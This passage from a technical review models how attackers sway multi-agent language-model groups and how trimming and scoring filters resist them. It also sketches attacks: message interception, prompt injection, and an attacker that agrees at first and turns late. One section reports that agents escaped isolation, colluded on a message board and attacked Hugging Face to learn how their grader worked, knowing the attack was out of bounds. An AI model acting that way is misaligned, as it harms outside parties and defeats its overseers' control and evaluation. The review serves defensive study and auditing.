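Suppose five agents give the right answer a probability of 0.3, and a sixth has worked the problem out and stays at 1. If the other five use trimming with F = 1, they discard the sixth agent's opinion every round and stay at 0.3, however long the discussion lasts. With anchoring and a peer pull of 0.9 instead, they would reach 0.75. Trimming thus reduces a lone dissenter's influence more than anchoring does, even when the dissenter is right.

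A second dissenter changes this. If two of the six stay at 1, each of the others drops one of them, keeps the other, and moves a quarter of the way to 1 every round, so all four eventually reach 1. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) gives network conditions under which leaders can bring agents that trim to any value. Two attackers with the same false opinion would succeed in the same way, so setting F to 1 raises the number of attackers needed to capture the network from one to two. Raising F protects against more attackers, but it also makes agents ignore larger minorities that happen to be right.

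This is a serious drawback for groups that solve problems, because often only one member finds the mistake. It matters less when the group can agree on any value, as in clock synchronization.

### Trimming with language-model agents

Anand and Pappas tested the second kind of task. They had 15 honest agents, all running a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, try to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50 while hostile agents pushed some of them toward higher numbers and others toward lower ones. In some trials, a program filtered out the extreme numbers before the agents saw them. In theory, a complete network can withstand B attackers if it has at least 3B + 1 agents. Without the filter, the agents often failed to agree even when the number of attackers was well below that limit. With it, they agreed in nearly every trial.

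In one test, Anand and Pappas set the filter for six attackers when there were really fewer.

| Hostile agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from ten trials. In the top row, the filter helped even without any attackers. It discarded twelve numbers a round and left each agent a few from the middle of the list, which made it easy to agree on one. This probably explains some of the benefit in the other rows too. The attackers also pushed toward the extremes, which the filter removes, and Anand and Pappas note that a number inside the honest agents' range could get past it. On another, densely linked network, the agents mostly agreed without the filter, and it added little.

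Written answers have no highest and lowest values to discard, so Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, have each agent score its neighbours' answers for correctness and discard up to F of those it rates below its own. They tested this on 500 mathematics problems, with F set to 3 and groups of seven agents: four running Qwen3-4B, two running a weaker model and one attacker. Over six rounds, the stronger agents' accuracy rose from about 68% to 71%, and the weaker agents' accuracy rose from about 43% to between 55% and 60%.

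Lee and colleagues also tested four GPT-5.6 Sol agents alongside three attackers on problems from a mathematics competition. With an earlier method, which relies on each agent's own report of its confidence, the Sol agents got only 10% of the problems right, because the attackers always reported full confidence. With the new filter, they got 93% right. But each Sol agent had solved every problem before the discussion began, so discussion could not improve their accuracy, and even the filtered discussion reduced it slightly.

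The classical limit requires ten agents to tolerate three attackers. Lee and colleagues can work with seven because they prove a weaker guarantee, that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score it gives a reliable agent. This guarantees little if the agent judges answers poorly. Lee and colleagues name overconfident agents as a main weakness, since they rate correct peers below themselves and discard their answers. Scoring also adds one model call per agent per round, which raises the total from 49 calls to 91 for seven agents and six rounds.

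### When the agent has already read the argument

In the averaging model, an opinion with zero weight has no effect. With language models, this depends on whether the opinion is discarded before it reaches the prompt. Anand and Pappas remove a bare number before the agent's prompt is written, so it can't affect the agent. Abedini and colleagues leave the attacker's whole message in the prompt and add a low score, so the agent still reads the argument and has to follow an instruction to discount it. Ministral, which also had trouble keeping to its assigned traits, still gave in 35% of the time with occasional updates.

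The filter of Lee and colleagues is in between. One call reads and scores all the answers, and a second call writes the new answer from those that remain. The second call doesn't see the discarded answers, but a persuasive argument could earn a wrong answer a high score in the first. Lee and colleagues don't test this, because their attackers replay wrong answers from a weaker model without arguing for them.

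Discarding a message late may also fail to undo its effect. In the experiments of Abedini and colleagues, each prompt includes the agent's own previous reasoning and a short memory note. An agent that accepted the attacker's claim in round two therefore sees it again in round three, restated in the agent's own words, even if a filter has removed the attacker by then. Honest peers can also repeat the claim, and their messages carry their own good trust scores. In the petFood discussion, a filter would have had to act before the hub's first revision.

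A program can filter numbers by sorting them, without understanding them. To filter arguments, something has to read each message and decide whether the agents should see it. If that reader is another language model, the attacker's argument may persuade it too.

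## What the models can say about deployed agent systems

The experiments so far mostly use groups whose members all answer the same question and revise their answers over several rounds. Many working systems are built differently. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests one such arrangement on financial research. A lead agent gives one worker the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, then combines their reports. Each worker answers a different question, so it is unclear what their "average opinion" would be.

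### Divided work, few rounds and checked answers

Suppose one worker agent correctly reports a company's revenue as 100, and another reports its costs as 60 when they are actually 80. The lead agent then calculates a profit of 40 instead of 20. No other agent has looked up the costs, so the wrong figure has a weight of 1, and adding workers to other parts of the job doesn't dilute it. The formulas for the attacker's share don't cover this case.

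They also describe opinions that have stopped moving, whereas a lead may collect reports only once or twice. The next table shows how far benign agents have moved toward a fully stubborn attacker if the discussion stops early. It uses the earlier group of six, with anchoring of 0.2, inertia of 0.75 and equal attention to all peers.

| Attacker's position | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | In the end |
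|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Complete network | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Leaf of a star (effect on the hub) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| Leaf of a star (effect on other leaves) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Short discussions weaken every attacker, but they increase a hub attacker's relative advantage. After one round, a hub attacker has moved its readers five times as far as an attacker in a complete network has, and this ratio eventually falls to three.

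Tools are a bigger departure. In the software tasks that Kim and colleagues used, agents can run tests on their code, and the Friedkin–Johnsen equation has no term for a test result. We could add the test as a stubborn agent that is always right. But then an agent whose code fails would settle somewhere between the test and a colleague who insists that the code works, when it should just fix the code. (A test only catches the faults it looks for, so an attacker's code could pass and still do harm.)

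### Errors with and without a lead agent

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task set and structure, with models up to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They didn't plant an attacker, so their results concern ordinary mistakes. The last column below is a new calculation from their average success rates.

| Structure | Tasks completed | Trace-level error amplification | Failures relative to a single agent |
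|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined at the end | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Lead and workers | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Lead and workers who also talk to each other | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The figure of 17.2 for independent agents is a measure of trace-level amplification, which estimates the extra work caused by failed coordination from the length of the agents' records. It is not the increase in wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, a little more than their average success rates imply. Trace-level amplification didn't significantly predict success by itself once their regression included the other measures.

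The independent agents never read each other's work, so persuasion can't explain why they did worst. Their outputs went into the final answer without any comparison, so their mistakes did too. In the opinion model, the same isolation prevents an attacker from influencing the other agents. An operator who cuts links to stop an attacker may therefore lose some of the checking that those links made possible.

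A lead agent has a similar double role. It can catch a worker's mistake before it reaches the answer, which is how Kim and colleagues explain the low amplification under a lead. The star formulas show the danger of a compromised lead, but these experiments don't include one. They do include weak leads, and on a web-research task, strong workers under a weak lead did better than weak workers under a strong one in all three model families. With Anthropic's models, a weak lead with strong workers scored 0.42, against 0.32 when every agent was strong. These results don't contradict the hub's advantage, because a weak lead can pass on good work, while a stubborn one replaces it.

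The regression was better at predicting which structure would do best than how well it would do. It identified the best structure for 87% of the held-out combinations, compared with 20% by chance, but explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates. Opinion models are probably also better at ranking options than at predicting exact rates, since the order of the attacker's positions held up in experiments much better than any particular success rate.

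### When errors spread by copying

A worker that pastes a wrong figure into its report hasn't averaged anything. *From Spark to Fire* treats such errors like an infection, which an agent either carries or doesn't. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), an error grows at first if

βρ(A) > δ.

Here β measures how readily agents pick up the error from others, δ is the rate at which they drop it, and ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of A, the matrix of links between agents. If every link counts as 1, ρ(A) is 5 in a complete network of six agents and about 2.2 in a star of the same size. When 30% of carriers drop the error each round (δ = 0.3), the error keeps spreading in the complete network if β exceeds 0.06 and in the star if β exceeds 0.13.

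Averaging has no such threshold. The two models also suggest different priorities, because a copied error spreads more easily through a complete network than through a star, while the hub of a star has the most influence over opinions. *From Spark to Fire* reports that its simulated curves closely follow the observed spread of errors in star, chain and mesh networks, and Abedini and colleagues report a close fit for their equation. Either model can fit a curve that rises and then levels off, so an operator has to compare the two on the same data.

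### Do agents on Moltbook influence each other?

Moltbook is a social platform where AI agents write the posts and replies. An agent there can reply to a post and never return to the subject, unlike an agent in a debate experiment. Long comment threads are therefore evidence that agents answer each other, but not that any agent has changed its view.

Probine and colleagues mention agent-run platforms as one of the reasons for their work. They compare their model with models in which agents ignore each other, and the same comparison could serve as a first test for influence on a deployed platform. If a model that ignores an agent's neighbours predicts its later posts as well as one that includes them, there is no evidence of influence. Their own agents took part in simulated discussions with assigned stances, so their results don't show whether agents on Moltbook influence each other.

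The test is harder to interpret on a live platform. Agents that run on the same model may drift toward the same opinion without reading each other. They may also react to the same news or choose threads they already agree with, and their owners can rewrite their instructions at any time. A platform could avoid these problems by randomly choosing which agents see a reply, then comparing what they write later with what the other agents write.

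If the agents do influence each other, an attacker may gain influence by posting often. In the simulations of Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, each user's chance of writing the next post is proportional to how active that user is. Among 20 agents that all read each other, an attacker that posts three times as often as each of the others writes about 14% of what each reader sees, compared with 5% if all post equally often. Whether its influence grows as much depends on how readers respond to repetition. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also tried assigning users to argue against the manipulators, and changing who sees what. Both reduced polarisation, but generally not to its level without manipulation.

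### Why agents joined the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's systems clearly affected each other's behaviour. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether they can exploit known software weaknesses. It meant to keep them isolated, but some found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 eventually used one message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on the main independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

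Many of the 1,200 agents weren't active during the attack, so the participation rate of 700 out of 1,200 understates how readily agents joined. Of the 533 agents already on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined quickly. Soon after one agent confirmed an initial breach, participation rose from about 20%. We can compare three explanations for this.

The first is opinion averaging, in which agents would gradually persuade each other that the attack was acceptable. METR reports that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. Their reasoning doesn't show a change of opinion about whether the attack was acceptable. They may have changed their minds about something else, such as whether it would be useful, but METR doesn't measure such opinions.

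Copying fits the timing better, because agents that arrived during the attack joined very soon after finding the board. But the same pattern would appear if each agent read the news of the breach and decided independently.

The evidence most directly supports a common goal. The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they already wanted to fool the automated grader. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. In their reasoning, the agents also mentioned helping the other agents' cheating research and a general wish to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, a sacrifice that an averaging equation can't represent.

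Instructions from other agents probably mattered as well, and an agent can carry out an assignment without changing its opinion. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. METR notes that agents may have taken assignments as instructions. An OpenAI researcher said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, though METR didn't investigate whether this explains what they did.

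One belief on the board does resemble an opinion in the model's sense. The agents thought the grader would read their records to check how they had reached their answers. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. The belief apparently came from a paper that many agents had read, and agents then repeated it to newcomers on the board. It persisted through more than 70,000 messages and files. This looks like a shared misreading that discussion reinforced, and it could last without a stubborn agent.

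The group also doesn't fit the assumption of a fixed network. New agents arrived in batches, and a large number stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal OpenAI model, so many could have reached the same decision without any persuasion. Still, they didn't all behave alike. A comment on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes an agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

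These conclusions are tentative. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long records, and that model also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable. The investigation also had no comparison group without a message board, so we can't estimate how much the board raised participation.

The records could still help show whether agents joined the attack by copying others or because they shared a goal. METR reconstructed when each agent found the board and when it joined. If, among agents that already knew about the breach, those that had read messages from more participants were more likely to join, that would favour copying. If the number of participants made no difference, a common goal would be the better explanation.

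### Threats the equations leave out

Abedini and colleagues assume that the attacker sends messages only in the normal format and only in its own turn, and that it can't rewrite another agent's instructions. Several realistic attacks violate these assumptions.

An attacker could alter messages between agents even if every agent is honest. Abedini and colleagues cite an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle, in which intercepting a single channel was enough to steer a group's decisions. Trust scores can make such an attack more effective, because the receiver judges the altered message by the sender's good reputation. In the equations, the attacker takes over whatever weight the receiver gives to the sender, so intercepting everything a hub sends is as effective as controlling the hub.

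An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads, which is called prompt injection. An agent that obeys may become a second attacker by passing the instructions on. Abedini and colleagues mention one experiment in which a single image set off a chain of such failures among agents that can read images. An infection model describes this more naturally than an averaging model does.

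If weights are fixed, an attacker does poorly by agreeing with the group at first and changing its position later. In the complete network of six from the table above, an attacker that turns only in the last round moves the others by 0.04, compared with 0.17 if it had disagreed long enough for opinions to settle. But if its earlier agreement has raised its weight from 0.2 to 0.6, it moves them by 0.12 in that one round and leaves them no time to object.

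Copies of one model can all be wrong together even without an attacker. If six agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all six will be wrong together about once in a million questions. If they share a flaw that makes them all answer 5% of questions wrongly, they will be wrong together at least 5% of the time. An opinion model starts from the agents' first answers, so it would predict quick agreement on these questions without showing that the agreed answer is wrong.

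### Which questions the models can help with

These models are most useful for comparisons. For example, they can show that a compromised hub is likely to move the group further than a compromised leaf, or that an attacker will have less effect if the discussion ends after two rounds. Operators can also use them to decide what to log: each agent's answer before it reads any others, each revised answer with a probability, which agent read which message and when, and any tool results that arrived in between. Most disputes about fit in the earlier experiments would be easier to settle with complete logs.

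The chance that each agent is compromised must be estimated separately from the models, and it can change which agents should be protected first. In the star of six at ψ = 0.5, a hub attacker moves the benign agents by 0.50 on average and a leaf attacker by 0.075. Suppose the hub has no web access and a 0.1% chance of compromise, while each of the five leaves browses freely and has a 1% chance. The expected shift is then 0.0005 from the hub and 0.00375 from the five leaves combined, more than seven times as much.

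The models can't predict an absolute attack success rate for a new system, because the weights depend on the prompts, the topic and the arguments. If the system checks its answers, the outcome depends on both how far opinions move and what the checks catch.

### Auditing a system with scripted peers

An operator whose agents divide the work should use a simpler test, putting an error in one worker's report in a hundred trial runs and counting how often it reaches the final answer. Influence weights are useful when several agents answer the same question. Suppose an operator runs six such agents, which all read each other's answers, and one has the title "domain expert". The figures below are invented to show the method.

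To measure peer pull, the operator records the solo answer of one ordinary agent with its real system prompt, then replaces its five peers with scripts. In one set of runs, all five scripts present arguments that a claim has a probability of 0.1. In the other, they present equally good arguments for 0.9. Both sets start from the same solo answer. Suppose the agent's final opinion averages 0.42 in the first set and 0.82 in the second. The peers' opinions differ by 0.80 between the sets and the agent's final opinions by 0.40, so the peer pull, ψ, is 0.40/0.80 = 0.5. Subtracting one set's average from the other's cancels out the agent's first answer and its built-in leaning.

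The first round gives the other weights. If the two sets differ by 0.16 after one round, the agent gives its peers a weight of 0.16/0.80, or 0.2, per round. Since ψ is 0.5, the fixed terms (the initial opinion and any leaning) together also have a weight of 0.2, which leaves 0.6 for the current opinion. The equation then predicts a difference of 0.26 after two rounds and 0.31 after three. If the difference jumps to 0.40 in round two, or starts to shrink, the weights aren't constant.

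Next, the operator changes one script at a time and leaves the other four at 0.1. Dividing each shift by 0.40 gives that peer's influence weight.

| Scripts changed from 0.1 to 0.9 | Shift in the agent's final opinion | Influence weight |
|---|---|---|
| The "domain expert" only | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Any one of the other four | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| All five | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The most important check is whether the five separate shifts in this table add up to the joint shift, as they must if the agent averages. They do here, since 0.16 plus four times 0.06 is 0.40. Each separate shift should also be about the same when the other four scripts argue for 0.9. If each peer alone shifts the agent by 0.01 but all five together shift it by 0.40, the agent is probably following the majority, and the averaging model doesn't apply, however well it fits the logs of ordinary discussions.

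Each setting needs many runs because language models vary from one run to the next. If final opinions have a standard deviation of 0.2 between repeats, about 50 runs per setting give a standard error of 0.04 on the joint shift. Measuring a shift of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 200 runs per setting. Each run takes less compute because the other agents are scripted and only one is live.

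The operator should also repeat the joint test with the agent's tools switched on. If the shift falls from 0.40 to nearly zero when the agent can look up the answer, the estimate of ψ applies only to questions the agent can't answer with its tools.

Finally, the weights have to predict results they weren't fitted to. If the other agents have similar weights, the formula for a complete network predicts that an attacker in the expert's role will move the benign agents 29% of the way toward its opinion, and one in an ordinary role 13%. The operator can test this on new questions with all the benign agents live, using an attacker fixed at 0.05 in one run and 0.95 in the next. The operator should use the same questions to test two rival predictions: that agents keep their solo answers, and that they adopt the majority's. If either rival predicts the agents' final opinions as well as the equation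 does, the operator has no reason to use the equation. If the expert attacker moves the group 5% or 70% of the way instead of 29%, the measured number is still useful for that layout, but the operator shouldn't use the fitted weights to predict results in another.
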